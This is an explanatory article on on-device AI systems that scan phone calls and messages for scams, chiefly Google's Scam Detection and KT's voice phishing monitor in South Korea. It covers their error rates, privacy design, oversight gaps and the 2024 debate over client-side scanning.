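# On-device AI that monitors private calls and messages for scams and abuse, and how it can be overseen

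## How a phone can judge a private conversation

On-device monitoring of private conversations uses an AI model on a person's own phone to analyse calls or messages and warn of a likely scam or abusive content. Because the model runs on the phone, the conversation need not go to a server. The monitor is the whole system, including the model, that analyses a conversation and decides whether to warn. A flag is the monitor's judgement that a call or message is probably a scam or abuse. Phone makers, carriers, messaging companies and at least one government have built such monitors. Many target voice phishing, in which a fraudulent caller talks the victim into paying or giving up secrets.

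In an ordinary scam, a woman answers a call from a man who says he works at her bank. He tells her that somebody is emptying her account and that she must move her savings to a "safe" account within minutes. Google introduced its call alerts with much the same example. According to Android Authority, the phone plays a sound and shows a warning when a supposed bank representative asks for an urgent transfer, a gift-card payment or a PIN, requests that real banks rarely make.

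### From sound to warning

The monitor first needs access to the call's audio. Android restricts call recording by outside apps, so the prototype call monitor that Park, Yoon and colleagues built for *I know my data doesn't leave my phone* (2025) had to use stored clips. A company that controls the phone's operating system does not have this restriction.

A speech recogniser then turns the sound into text. The prototype's recogniser had a word error rate of 14.7% on samples of Korean phishing calls, or about one mistake for every seven words. These errors may matter less than they seem to, since the models in *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams* (2026) did almost as well on uncorrected transcripts as on hand-corrected ones.

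The text goes to a classifier, a model that scores how closely the conversation resembles a scam. Park and colleagues trained and tested theirs on 175,732 transcripts of real phishing calls and messages, along with harmless calls, and it sorted 94.23% of the test cases correctly. But scoring a call after it ends is too late to help the woman in the example. A useful monitor scores the transcript as it grows, so its model has to work on incomplete conversations. *SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) prepared models for this by cutting 571 Korean scam calls into thousands of pieces, each containing only what the two people had said up to that point. "I'm calling from your bank" should score low, because real banks open that way too, and the score should rise when the caller demands an immediate transfer.

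When the score crosses a threshold, the phone warns its owner. According to Google's help page *Use Scam Detection*, the phone alerts the user by notification, sound and vibration if the likelihood of a scam is "high", which the page doesn't define with a number. The user can then end the call or tap "Not a scam". A lower threshold catches more scams, and catches them earlier, but causes more false alarms. Repeated scoring also causes more false alarms. A monitor that rescores every ten seconds has sixty chances to flag a harmless ten-minute call, so an error rate that is small per fragment can be large per call.

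A message monitor works from text rather than audio. Many messaging apps use end-to-end encryption, so only the devices of the people in the conversation can decrypt the messages. A draft definition from the IETF (2021), the body that sets internet standards, excludes systems in which the service provider decrypts messages on the way. The recipient's phone has to decrypt a message to display it, and the monitor reads the text there. This is a form of client-side scanning, which means checking content on the user's device, before encryption or after decryption, for material that someone has defined as unwanted. The term has negative connotations, largely because of proposals to report the results to the authorities. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a paper by fourteen security researchers, attacked those proposals.

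### Counting the errors

A monitor can flag a harmless conversation or miss a real scam, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show which mistake is more common. Kim and colleagues tested their models on conversations, half from scammers posing as prosecutors and half from a scenario in which a real police officer issues a summons. The table converts their results for one model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, into counts per 100 conversations. In each cell, the first number is for the model as its developer released it, and the second is for the model after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task).

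| | Flag | No flag |
|---|---|---|
| **Scam** | Caught scam: 50, then 31 | Missed scam: 0, then 19 |
| **Harmless** | False positive: 50, then 1 | Correctly left alone: 0, then 49 |

- **Recall** is the share of real scams that the monitor flags: 50 of 50 before fine-tuning, 31 of 50 (62%) after.
- **False positive rate** is the share of harmless conversations that it flags: 50 of 50 before, 1 of 50 (2%) after.
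- **Precision** is the share of flagged conversations that really are scams: 50 of 100 before, 31 of 32 (97%) after.
- **Base rate** is the share of all conversations that really are scams. Here it is 50%, because the researchers built the test that way.

The original model caught every scam, but only because it flagged everything. Fine-tuning stopped this, but the model then missed more than a third of the scams. High recall on its own is therefore weak evidence that a monitor works well. *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026) tested models that are now a few generations old, and found that five exceeded 90% recall but none exceeded 69% precision.

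The 50% base rate applies only in the laboratory. On a real phone, nearly every conversation is harmless, and precision falls as scams become rarer, even if recall and the false positive rate stay the same. The false positive rate also depends on which harmless conversations are tested. A buyer who knows that the monitor wrongly flags 2% of genuine police summonses still knows little about how often it would flag a genuine call from a bank's fraud department, or a son asking his mother for rent money.

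### Why the phone does the work

A messaging app's server can't read end-to-end encrypted messages, so they have to be analysed on a user's device. Ordinary phone calls lack that protection, and the reasons to analyse them on the phone are privacy and speed. *One Size Fits All?* (Wang, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) points out that encrypting a transcript on its way to a cloud model does not keep it secret, because the server has to decrypt it before the model can process it. Cloud providers also typically log and store what users submit. Speed matters because the warning has to reach the person being scammed before they transfer the money. A local model avoids the trip to a server and, as Google's *About Android AICore* notes, works without a network connection.

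A company could run a larger model on its servers instead of on the phone, and still promise not to see the conversation, by using a trusted execution environment. This is a hardware-protected part of a computer that can prove which code it runs and keeps the computer's operator from reading the data inside. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the hardware keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. The proof shows which code is running, but not whether users would accept what that code does.

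Keeping everything on the phone limits the size of the model. Models with more than roughly 9 billion parameters usually exceed a phone's memory, according to *Sustainability Is Not Linear* (2026). How much accuracy is lost by using a smaller model depends on how narrow the task is. In *Mobile AI Factory*, Li, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small models for ten tasks, including detecting spam in text messages. They measured spam detection by F1, an average of precision and recall that is high only when both are. A 258-megabyte model scored 0.913, and a 1.2-gigabyte model scored 0.961, the same as Claude Sonnet 5, a far larger cloud model. Before fine-tuning, the two small models had scored 0.235 and 0.000.

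A small model can match a large one on a task it was trained for but can be useless on others. Fraud is hard for such a model to detect because scammers change their stories, and a new story may fall outside its training examples until the next update.

Speed is the other problem, and it varies widely between phones. Li and colleagues ran one 0.6-billion-parameter model on several phones. A current flagship read text at 309 tokens (word fragments) a second, and a budget phone at 3.3. English speech runs at very roughly three tokens a second, so the budget phone would barely keep up with a conversation even if it didn't also have to transcribe it. Park and colleagues' prototype used two much smaller models but still took about 40% of the processor and warmed a 2017 Samsung phone by almost 16 °C. Manufacturers respond by putting different models on different phones. Even the same model can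 perform differently depending on how it is compressed. Li and colleagues compressed one small model with two standard methods, and it scored 0.767 with one and 0.659 with the other on a task of sorting user requests. An error rate measured on one phone may therefore not apply to another.

### Who learns of a flag

Suppose the caller in the example really works for the bank. If the monitor alerts only the user, a false positive frightens her and perhaps leads her to call back on the bank's published number. She heard the conversation, so she can overrule the warning. If the monitor also alerts somebody else (a bank, a parent, the police), the same mistake discloses something about an innocent conversation to a person who did not hear it, and she may be unable to undo that. This happens even if the phone sends no transcript, because the flag itself reveals something about what she and the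 caller discussed.

Abelson and colleagues distinguish software that protects the user, such as antivirus programs, from client-side scanning, which in their view works against the user. Yet they also count local warnings and notices to parents as forms of client-side scanning, and hold that their analysis applies whoever receives the notice. They are right about the technology, because a monitor that warns its user already has most of what it would need to report that user, and a software update could add the rest. However, the immediate harm from a mistaken warning still differs greatly from that of a mistaken report.

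Four questions bring out these differences in any particular system:

1. **Who writes and updates the model?** On many Android phones Google does both. Its AICore service installs new versions of Gemini Nano, the company's phone-sized model, in the background, and keeps the old version for up to three days in case the new one fails. Whoever controls the updates can change what counts as suspicious.
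2. **Is it on by default?** Google's call monitor is off until the user turns it on. A default setting decides how many people a monitor covers, and how many of them ever made a choice about it.
3. **Who learns of a flag?** It may be the user alone, or also a company, a relative or an authority. The answer should cover indirect routes, such as statistics that the phone sends back to the developer.
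4. **What can an outsider check?** An outsider might be a regulator, a researcher or a customer, and the things to check include the model, its error rates and its history of changes.

### Why ordinary oversight is weak here

The fourth question is usually the hardest to answer well. A company that filters content on its own servers can watch the filter work. Abelson and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which human reviewers settle doubtful cases and the company retrains the filter every day on the "report spam" clicks of millions of users. Logs, complaints and samples reviewed by staff each expose errors that the others miss.

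Errors are hard to review when the monitor runs on the phone. Google (2024) stated that its call monitor stores no audio or transcript, sends none off the phone, and leaves nothing that anyone could retrieve after the call. This is good privacy practice, but it leaves reviewers with nothing to sample. A user who gets a false alarm can complain but has no record to attach, and a bank employee whose call was cut off may never find out why. Missed scams are even harder to investigate, because the victim knows that the money is gone but cannot tell whether the score fell just short of the threshold or the monitor never ran.

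Developers could keep logs on the phone. The prototype in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026), a question-answering system on a small offline computer, recorded its evidence and scores for each query. The record-keeping rules of the EU's AI Act, where they apply, call for this sort of material. In a scam monitor, though, such a log would record the suspicious moments in someone's private life. Chung and Badhe (2026), in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary*, treat audit logs as sensitive data for this reason, and warn that abuse survivors and people who share a device may live with someone who can search its history.

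Chung and Badhe, both Google employees, argue that processing information locally does not establish that its use is justified. They scored the public documentation of four systems, including AICore, without testing the systems. To get the lowest passing grade on accountability, a system needed only a named owner or a specific promise of recourse or review of changes. They marked AICore "undetermined" because the documents did not show whether it met even that standard. They recommend that companies publish who is responsible, what review each update went through, and what happened when testers replayed the same cases on the new version.

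An outsider can test a phone without a company's help by playing scripted calls to it and counting the warnings. This estimates recall and the false positive rate for those scripts, on that handset and model version. Repeating the test after each update can reveal some changes in behaviour, but it will miss any that don't affect how the phone responds to the scripts. The tester can't measure precision in everyday use, because it depends on real calls that the tester can't hear.

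## Google's Scam Detection for calls and messages

Google demonstrated a call monitor at its developer conference in May 2024, six months before the public could try it. By December 2026, it was using the name Scam Detection for this monitor, a similar one for text messages, and another that labels notifications from chat apps. It had also added an optional mode that sends parts of a text conversation to a larger model on its servers. These tools differ in where the analysis happens and whether the user chose it.

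### From one country to thirteen

The first public test, in November 2024, covered English-speaking beta testers in the United States who owned Google's Pixel 6 phone or a newer model. In 2025 Google opened the beta to all English-speaking owners of a Pixel 9 or newer in the US. It also launched the message monitor in the US, the UK and Canada, as it announced in *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*. That monitor reads SMS and MMS, the older text-message formats, and RCS, their internet-based successor. Google justified both monitors by arguing that existing spam filters judge a call or message before the conversation starts, and so miss scams that begin innocently.

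Google has since widened the range of scams it looks for. It reported in *3 ways Android keeps you and your device safe* that the message monitor could also recognise cryptocurrency, toll-road and gift-card scams. Google's 2026 post *Staying One Step Ahead* extended the list to subtler scams, such as fake job offers and "romance baiting", in which the scammer builds a long relationship with the victim before proposing an investment. These scams show few of the usual warning signs, so Google used its Gemini on-device model to detect them on the newest flagship phones in the US, Canada and the UK. By then the message monitor was available in more than 20 countries.

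Google's help page now lists 13 countries where Scam Detection works for calls. The feature runs on the Pixel 6 and later in the US, and on the Pixel 9 and later in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Ireland, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Singapore, Spain and the UK. The cheaper Pixel 9a and 10a have it only in the US. The SIM card must come from a listed country and the phone must be in one, so a French user loses the protection on a trip to Brazil. The page describes the feature as exclusive to Pixels, but in the 2026 post Google announced it for Samsung's Galaxy S26 series in the US.

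In October 2026 Google announced that Scam Detection for chat notifications, which had also been exclusive to Pixels, would come to phones from Honor, Motorola, OnePlus, Oppo, Xiaomi and other makers worldwide. The phone marks a suspicious notification "likely scam", and tapping the mark brings up advice (Simons, 2026, *Your Android phone is getting these 4 new anti-scam features*). The notifications can come from other companies' messaging apps, so the monitoring extends beyond Google's own.

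*New advanced security and scam protection features for Android* (Lee and Farafonova, 2026) announced the latest additions on 1 December. According to *Google is making Android safer during calls with these latest updates* (Sharma, 2026), they bring on-device scam detection in Take a Message, a feature that handles missed calls, to seven more locations. Sharma also reports that scam detection is expanding worldwide. However, *Android December Scam Protections* (Kade, 2026), an AI-assisted article that quotes Google's post, identifies the worldwide feature as "fake call detection", which doesn't analyse speech.

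Fake call detection targets scammers who imitate one of the user's contacts. According to *Your Google Pixel Is Getting Smarter At Detecting Scam Calls* (Bradley, 2026), when a real contact calls, their phone sends a silent signal to the user's phone. If the signal is missing, the user's phone queries the contact's phone to check whether it is making a call, and warns the user if it isn't. Both people need Google's Phone app. The feature is on by default and covers calls that appear to come from contacts, which Scam Detection never monitors.

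### What happens during a call

Scam Detection monitors only some calls from strangers. Google says these are calls that "could be scams", but doesn't explain how the phone picks them. Gemini Nano analyses the conversation on a Pixel 9 or later, and smaller models do so on older Pixels. Both process the audio on the phone and, according to Google, keep none of it.

The unexplained first step, in which the phone selects suspicious calls, affects the error rates. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 calls from strangers are scams, and a monitor flags 80% of scams and 1% of harmless calls. If it checks all 1,000 calls, it catches eight scams and raises about ten false alarms, so fewer than half its warnings are right. If the phone first selects 100 suspicious calls, including eight of the ten scams, the monitor catches about six scams and raises about one false alarm. The selection makes each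 warning much more likely to be right, but it excludes two scams from monitoring. Testing only the model would therefore overestimate the share of scams that the whole system catches.

Excluding saved contacts has a similar drawback. It spares friends and relatives from analysis, and probably avoids many false alarms when family members ask for money. But a victim of romance baiting may well save the scammer's number after a few friendly exchanges, and the monitor then no longer checks the conversation.

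The person on the other end hears a beep at the start of the call and again every few minutes. Google says the beep is meant to let participants know that the feature is on. Callers learn very little from it unless they already know what it means, and a scammer who knows can hang up or change the script. The lawsuit *Ambriz v. Google* bears on whether US law requires the other party's consent to this kind of analysis. For text messages, Google describes no signal to the sender.

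### Off for calls, on for messages

Scam Detection is off by default for calls and on by default for messages. Google says this is because call audio is "more ephemeral" than messages, which the phone stores anyway. This reasoning has some merit. People expect speech to leave no record, and transcribing it creates a text that did not exist before, even if only for a moment. Spam filters, by contrast, have long examined the text messages stored on phones.

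Because Scam Detection is off by default for calls, people who never open their settings get no protection there, and they may include many of those whom scammers find easiest to fool. It is on by default for messages, so the same people are monitored without having chosen it. According to the 2025 post, users turn it off for messages through the wider Spam Protection setting, so refusing the analysis of conversations means giving up the ordinary spam filter too.

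Google redesigned this setting in October 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *Here's how you'll enable Enhanced Protection in Google Messages*, found signs in a test version of the app that a choice of protection levels would replace the old on-off switch. Ishii (2026), in *3段階選択。Google メッセージ「強化保護モード」設定*, reported that the lowest level was labelled "No protection (not recommended)". That label steers users towards keeping a monitor on, although they must still opt in to Enhanced protection, the most intrusive level.

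### When the analysis leaves the phone

Enhanced protection adds cloud models to message monitoring. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android adds AI-powered scam alerts, hangs up on bank impostors* that these models assess the context of a conversation with an unknown sender and try to identify the sender's intent. The phone may send parts of the conversation to Google's servers, according to Pixel Magazine's *Google Messages ganha proteção extra contra esquemas com Gemini* (2026). The mode also checks unfamiliar links with Gemini Nano on the phone, but this check also needs live information from the web and a recent flagship phone.

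The servers run Private AI Compute, Google's system for processing personal data in the cloud. Google says the system encrypts the data and handles it in a sealed space that nobody, including Google, can look into.

| | Calls | Messages, standard | Messages, enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Default** | Off | On | Off |
| **Conversations analysed** | Non-contacts, if the call could be a scam | Non-contacts | Non-contacts |
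| **Where the analysis runs** | Phone | Phone | Phone and Google's servers |
| **What leaves the phone, according to Google** | Nothing | Nothing, unless the user reports the sender | Parts of the conversation |
| **Signal to the other person** | Beep | None described | None described |

With the standard setting, message text reaches Google only if the user reports a sender, in which case Google and the phone carriers receive the sender's details and recent messages. With the enhanced setting, text can leave the phone before anyone has judged it suspicious. The user has agreed to this, but the sender hasn't, and most senders outside a person's contacts are not scammers but people such as plumbers, new colleagues and doctors' receptionists. End-to-end encryption, if the conversation uses it, still works between the two phones. The recipient's phone decrypts the message as usual, then encrypts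 part of it again for a server that belongs to neither person.

Outsiders also lose a way to check Google's promises. A researcher can disconnect a phone from the internet and see whether the standard monitor still responds to a message that has already arrived. A response shows that the analysis can run locally, although the phone could still send data later. When an enhanced phone sends encrypted data to Google, the researcher can see the transmission but not what the server does with the data.

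Attestation, the hardware's proof of which code it runs, has to fill that gap. In a system of this kind it usually works as follows:

1. The server's processor computes a fingerprint of the code it has loaded and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built into the hardware.
2. The phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of versions it accepts.
3. If they match, the phone encrypts the messages so that only that protected environment can decrypt them.

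The promise that even Google can't read the messages therefore depends on the hardware keeping out the computer's operator and on the phone refusing to send anything to a server that fails the check. To verify a promise that the server deletes the messages, or uses them only to look for scams, somebody independent also has to read the code and confirm that it produces the fingerprint, because the fingerprint identifies the code without revealing what it does. If Google writes the server code and can also add any version to the list of accepted versions without telling anyone, attestation protects users far better from a rogue employee or an intruder than from a decision by the company.

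Google says that the mode leaves out conversations with contacts, but the app on the phone enforces this, so checks on the server can't verify it. If a faulty update made the app send family chats as well, every check on the server would still succeed. Attestation can prove that a particular model read the messages, but not that the model is accurate. It would still succeed if the model wrongly flagged every message from a plumber.

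### The argument of 2024

Privacy researchers objected to Scam Detection within a day of its first demonstration. Google had said it would build the feature into a future version of Android, the operating system on roughly three-quarters of the world's smartphones. *Google's call-scanning AI could dial up censorship by default, privacy experts warn* (Lomas, 2024) collected the objections. Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging app Signal, called the feature "incredibly dangerous" because it prepared the way for scanning on every device. Whittaker thought it was a short step from detecting scams to detecting patterns associated with seeking reproductive care or with whistleblowing by technology workers.

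Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, predicted that AI models would check people's calls and texts for illicit behaviour and report it. Service providers would then carry a message only if it came with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that the message was checked without revealing what it said. Apps that didn't scan would be shut out. He thought this would be technically practical within a decade.

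Nadim Kobeissi, also a cryptographer, replied the next day in *Critique of the TechCrunch Article on Google's Call-Scanning AI* (2024). Kobeissi called Green's argument a slippery-slope fallacy because it assumed that one use must lead to worse ones, and thought the real question was where the data went. Apple's abandoned 2021 plan to look for child abuse images was dangerous, Kobeissi argued, because it was designed to report users, whereas Google's monitor would warn only the person holding the phone. Kobeissi compared the monitor to the spam filter in Apple's Mail program, which had read people's email locally for years without alarming anyone. Kobeissi accepted that fears about later misuse were "somewhat reasonable" but said the critics had offered no evidence that Google planned any.

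Two and a half years later, the specific predictions have not come true. All the categories Google has announced are kinds of fraud, and the company doesn't describe reporting anything to the authorities. Scam Detection doesn't involve the compulsory proofs that Green predicted, though Green's ten-year forecast runs until 2034. This evidence is limited because outsiders know the categories from Google's announcements, not from inspecting the model. If Google added a category without announcing it, users would notice only when a strange warning appeared.

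Events have better supported Whittaker's broader claim, that the feature would lay a path. It began as a test on one company's phones in one country. It now covers calls in 13 countries, and the notification version is coming to phones from most large Android makers. Michael Veale, a technology law scholar at University College London, warned in 2024 that legislators would want to use this infrastructure for other purposes, and much more of it is now in place. Kobeissi's comparison to spam filters only partly addresses this concern, because mail filters never gave anyone a way to listen to phone calls.

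Lukasz Olejnik, an independent privacy researcher who welcomed the anti-scam feature, had described a possible progression in which a model could display a warning, then stop the user from continuing, then report the user. Android already does more than warn. It ends a call if the caller claims to be from a participating bank and the bank's app can't confirm that the bank is calling, and it blocks certain security settings during calls with unknown numbers. These measures depend on the bank's confirmation or the user's contact list, not on what anyone says, and the monitor that analyzes the conversation still only warns the user.

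Kobeissi's defence depended on the processing staying "completely local". According to Google, calls still meet that condition, and so do messages under the standard setting. Messages under Enhanced protection don't. Kobeissi worried chiefly about transfers without the user's consent, and because this mode is opt-in, it arguably addresses that worry for the phone's owner, though not for the sender. Critics expected Google to change what the monitor looks for. So far Google has kept it to fraud, but has relaxed the limit on where the processing happens. The record doesn't support the charge that Scam Detection is already a censorship tool, but it does show that keeping the processing on the phone is a product decision Google can change.

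### What Google has published about errors

Google's launch posts, help page and Samsung announcement give no precision, recall or false positive rate for Scam Detection. The help page says the feature is "not 100% accurate" and that scammers constantly change their tactics. In the 2025 post, Google wrote that Gemini Nano "outperformed other models" in its testing, but didn't say by how much or on which measure. If that is right, Scam Detection is weaker on a Pixel 6, 7 or 8 than on newer phones, and owners can't tell how much weaker.

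Google has instead published totals, and says that Android protects people from more than 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month. According to a footnote, this figure counts every call or message that Android blocked and every warning of possible spam or scams, so it includes ordinary junk filtered out before any conversation began. For Scam Detection itself, Pixel Magazine attributes to Google a figure of a little over 5 million suspicious calls and messages a month. If both figures are right and comparable, Scam Detection accounts for about 0.05% of the larger total.

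Even the smaller number includes both correct and mistaken flags. Five million flags a month would include 500,000 false alarms at 90% precision and 2.5 million at 50%. The total would look equally impressive in either case, and it would rise if Google made the monitor flag more readily.

Comparisons between phones don't show how well Scam Detection works. Google reported that the security firm Leviathan scored phones on 33 security features, giving the Pixel 10 Pro 31 points and the iPhone 17 Pro 23.25. A phone can earn points for having a scam warning even if the warning seldom works. Google paid for an earlier Leviathan comparison, from February 2025, according to its own footnote. Google's *How Android provides the most effective protection to keep you safe* (2025) cites a survey that found Android users 58% more likely than iPhone users to report receiving no scam texts. The survey is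 more relevant, but it relies on memory, compares two groups that may differ in other ways, and can't separate the effect of Scam Detection from that of the phone's other filters.

The remaining evidence comes from users. Google says a survey of beta testers found that the alerts had helped people to be more cautious, but gives no numbers. It also describes how Majik B., an IT professional in California, took a convincing call from a fake bank, saw the warning, hung up and found no fraudulent charge in the bank's app. There is no reason to doubt this story, and it shows that the monitor can work on a real call that had fooled a careful person. But a company blog is less likely to include a story about someone who hung up on their real bank because of a false alarm.

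Google's decision to keep no recordings partly explains this lack of information. For messages, a user who reports a scam sends Google the recent messages, but the 2025 post mentions no way to send in a harmless conversation flagged by mistake. Google could still publish laboratory results. It must have had test conversations to conclude that Gemini Nano did better than the smaller models, and it could publish each model's recall and false positive rate on them without storing any customer's calls. The same test could show how many more scams the cloud model catches than the one on the phone, which people would need to know before deciding whether Enhanced protection is worth sending their messages to a server.

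## KT's call monitor in South Korea and its link to banks

Unlike Google, KT, one of South Korea's three mobile carriers, has published an accuracy figure for its call monitor, along with an estimate of the money saved. KT also passes flags to a bank, which can delay a customer's transfer. It matters what the accuracy figure measures, because a false positive in KT's system can stop a payment, while one on a Pixel only alarms its owner.

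### From victims' recordings to a phone app

The best examples for training a scam detector are recordings of real crimes, and in June 2024 six South Korean agencies agreed to supply them to companies. According to Asia Business Daily's *Breakthrough in Using Call Data for Developing AI to Prevent Voice Phishing*, the Financial Supervisory Service collects recordings from victims and passes them to the National Forensic Service, the state crime laboratory, which removes identifying details before companies receive them. SK Telecom, a rival carrier, was first in line, with about 21,000 calls. KT trained its model on more than 25,000 recordings, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Announces 1 Trillion Won Investment*.

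KT announced the monitor in October 2024. The phone transcribes the call as people speak, and a model looks for signs of fraud such as requests for ID cards, passwords or money, according to Asia Business Daily's *KT Develops AI Service to Detect Voice Phishing Voices*. Mobile World Live's *KT trials voice phishing detection* adds that the model is a small language model, a smaller version of the kind used in chatbots, and that KT planned to put it into WhoWho, a spam-blocking app with 6 million users. KT launched the monitor publicly on 22 January 2025.

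The monitor warns at two levels, "caution" and "danger". Customers of any carrier can use it, but only on Android. Asia Business Daily's *Voice Phishing Surging Over Lunar New Year, Detected in Real Time* notes that they have to install a second app, WhoWho Call Recording, presumably because Android restricts recording.

Version 2.0, which KT launched on 30 July 2025, added one check that compares the caller's voice with those of known voice phishing criminals and another that looks for speech AI has generated or altered. Version 3.0 followed in November 2026 and also analyses the caller's manner of speaking, according to Edaily's *“말투·목소리까지 분석해 보이스피싱 잡는다”…KT, AI 탐지 3.0 출시* (2026). Financial News' *Responding to Disasters and Voice Phishing with AI* (2026) reported that KT had said before the launch that this would include intonation and speaking speed.

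The newer checks are harder for users to verify, because a user can judge a demand for money but not whether the caller's intonation resembles a criminal's. An honest call-centre worker hurrying through a script may also sound much like a scammer doing the same.

### What the 90.3% measures

After two months, KT announced a "detection accuracy" of 90.3%. Asia Business Daily's *KT AI Voice Phishing Detection Service Prevents 16 Billion KRW in Damage* reports that KT had analysed 1,528 calls that the monitor flagged as "caution" or "danger". The figure therefore seems to be precision, the share of flags that were correct, which would mean that about 1,380 flags were right and 148 were wrong. It can't be recall, the share of scams that were caught, because the sample excluded any scams the monitor missed.

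In 392 of the calls, about a quarter, KT confirmed that the number was on the police blacklist or that the caller was impersonating a prosecutor or police officer. KT hasn't explained how it established that about 988 others were scams. If only the 392 were, precision was 26%. That figure is surely too low, since a blacklist contains only numbers that somebody has already reported, but precision reaches 90% only if the unexplained cases were also scams.

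Commsrisk's *False Positives for Voice Phishing AI on Korean Phones*, an article on a telecoms trade site, quotes a Korean report that describes the 1,528 as "verifiable" calls. If KT left out flags that it couldn't verify, the result probably looked better than it was, because a flag on a blacklisted number is easy to confirm, while a flag on a call from someone's landlord may never be resolved. Commsrisk also objected that KT gave no figure for how often the monitor flags legitimate calls.

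KT said some of the mistakes occurred on ordinary calls about billing and payment collection. It planned to improve the model and update its whitelist, a list of numbers the monitor trusts. A whitelist can prevent these mistakes for a large card company whose numbers KT knows, but it helps much less when a plumber calls about an unpaid invoice.

The analysis shows that KT could count the flagged calls, check numbers against a blacklist and identify impersonations of the police. KT says the monitor doesn't send call data off the phone for analysis, but some information about the calls must have reached the company, whether from the app or from users' reports, even if no recording did.

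KT's figures for the first half of 2025 come from Asia Business Daily's *KT Commercializes Real-Time Voice Phishing Detection with Speaker Recognition*, and those for the full year come from Kim (2026), *Samsung Electronics, 3 mobile carriers detect voice phishing in real time*.

| Period | Calls analysed | Accuracy | What KT says it prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First two months** | Not given | 90.3% | 16 billion won in losses |
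| **First half of 2025** | 14.6 million | 91.6% | 71 billion won in losses |
| **All of 2025** | 46.8 million | 97.2% in the last quarter | About 3,000 scams |

The rise to 97.2% could mean that the model improved, or that KT raised the threshold and the monitor missed more scams as a result. KT's other numbers don't settle which. At the 41 million won per scam that KT used in its first estimate, 71 billion won corresponds to about 1,730 scams in the first half of the year, or 119 per million calls. That leaves about 1,270 for the second half, or 39 per million. A higher average loss would make the drop smaller but wouldn't remove it. KT may have made the monitor more cautious about flagging calls, the newer users may have attracted fewer scammers, or there may have been fewer scams overall.

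Knowing the monitor's recall, the share of scam calls it catches, would help settle the matter, and KT could estimate it without anyone's recordings. When a victim reports a loss, the police could ask whether the monitor was running and whether it gave a warning. Among victims who had it running, the share who got no warning would at least show how often it fails the people who most need it.

### The money KT says it saved

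KT calculated its first savings figure, 16.07 billion won, by multiplying 392 by the average loss per voice phishing case. The government put that average at about 41 million won (roughly US$30,000) for 2024.

KT's estimate assumes that, without a warning, each of the 392 calls would have cost the customer the average loss. But that average comes from cases people reported, mostly after losing money, and many people hang up on a fake prosecutor without being warned. If one in ten of these customers would have paid, the saving was 1.6 billion won. The estimate also assumes that everyone heeded the warning. KT did count only confirmed cases, rather than all 1,380 flags it considered correct.

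KT's full-year claim of 3,000 prevented scams looks high against national figures. Police recorded 23,360 voice phishing cases in 2025, according to Park Gwang-ha's *AI 보이스피싱 탐지, 대통령상 받았다* (2026). WhoWho had 6 million users in 2024, roughly one in nine South Koreans, and a group of that size would expect about 2,700 cases. KT's claim implies that without the monitor, its users would have suffered 3,000 cases on top of those that did occur, even if all 6 million had it running. Many of the 3,000 probably would not have lost anything, although scammers may favour WhoWho's users or the app may have grown a great deal.

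### Why rare scams produce so many false alarms

KT's figures also have to be read against the base rate, which is the share of calls that are scams. Suppose, as an illustration that uses no KT data, that a monitor analyses one million calls, of which 100 are scams. With a recall of 90%, it catches 90 of them. If it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless calls, it raises 9,999 false alarms, and fewer than one warning in a hundred is correct. The table shows how these results change when the false positive rate falls and everything else stays the same.

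| False positive rate | Scams caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| **0.1%** | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| **0.01%** | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| **0.001%** | 90 | 10 | 90% |

For 90% of its alerts to be correct, a monitor can therefore wrongly flag only about one harmless call in 100,000. The model that Kim and colleagues fine-tuned in the laboratory wrongly flagged one genuine police summons in 50.

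The invented base rate is of the same order of magnitude as the rate in KT's own figures. The monitor caught 3,000 scams in 46.8 million calls, or 64 per million, although the true rate is higher by however many it missed. At that rate, a precision of 97.2% means fewer than two false alarms per million calls. This is possible, since a whitelist can clear many harmless calls and a blacklist can confirm some scams without much help from the model. But it would be an extraordinary result for software that analyses compressed telephone speech, and it would be less surprising if KT had calculated the percentage only over flags that it could verify.

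KT almost certainly doesn't use "accuracy" in another possible sense, the share of all calls, flagged or not, that the monitor judged correctly. An error rate of 2.8% across 46.8 million calls would mean 1.3 million mistakes, nearly all of them false alarms. A monitor that never warned anybody would do far better on this measure, at over 99.9%.

### Matching callers to known criminals

Version 2.0's speaker recognition needed special permission because a voiceprint can identify a person. KT got it through a regulatory sandbox, which exempts a company from certain rules while it tests a new product. Park Gwang-ha reports that the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), South Korea's privacy regulator, spent ten months examining the design with KT and the National Forensic Service. They decided that the system would extract features from recordings of criminals in a form that nobody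 can turn back into speech, and would compare those features with callers' voices only on the user's phone. The PIPC also attached conditions on leaks, misuse and the rights of the people whose data the system uses.

With this design, a thief who copied the features from a phone couldn't play back anyone's voice. But the design doesn't prevent false matches, which become more common as more voices are added. Suppose the phone stores features from 1,000 criminals' voices and wrongly matches a stranger to any given one of them once in a million comparisons. Each call involves 1,000 comparisons, so about one harmless call in 1,000 would produce a false match, or about 1,000 false alarms in a million calls.

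Scam victims supply the recordings, and a victim might submit the wrong call, which could put the wrong person's voice in the file. That person would be worse off than someone whose voice matched an entry by chance. Every WhoWho user they called could see a warning, and they might never learn why people kept hanging up. To correct the error, KT would have to find the entry and remove it from every phone.

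Park Gwang-ha reports that the carriers' monitors had given 5,782 "dangerous voice" warnings by September 2026. KT alone analyses tens of millions of calls a year, so this count suggests a strict threshold for warnings. It doesn't show how many of the warnings were correct.

The check for synthetic speech has a different weakness, because an artificial voice is becoming a less reliable sign of fraud. LG Uplus, the third carrier, now offers its customers an AI that answers calls from unknown numbers. As more honest callers and businesses use synthetic voices, the detector will flag more legitimate calls, even though it correctly identifies the voices as artificial.

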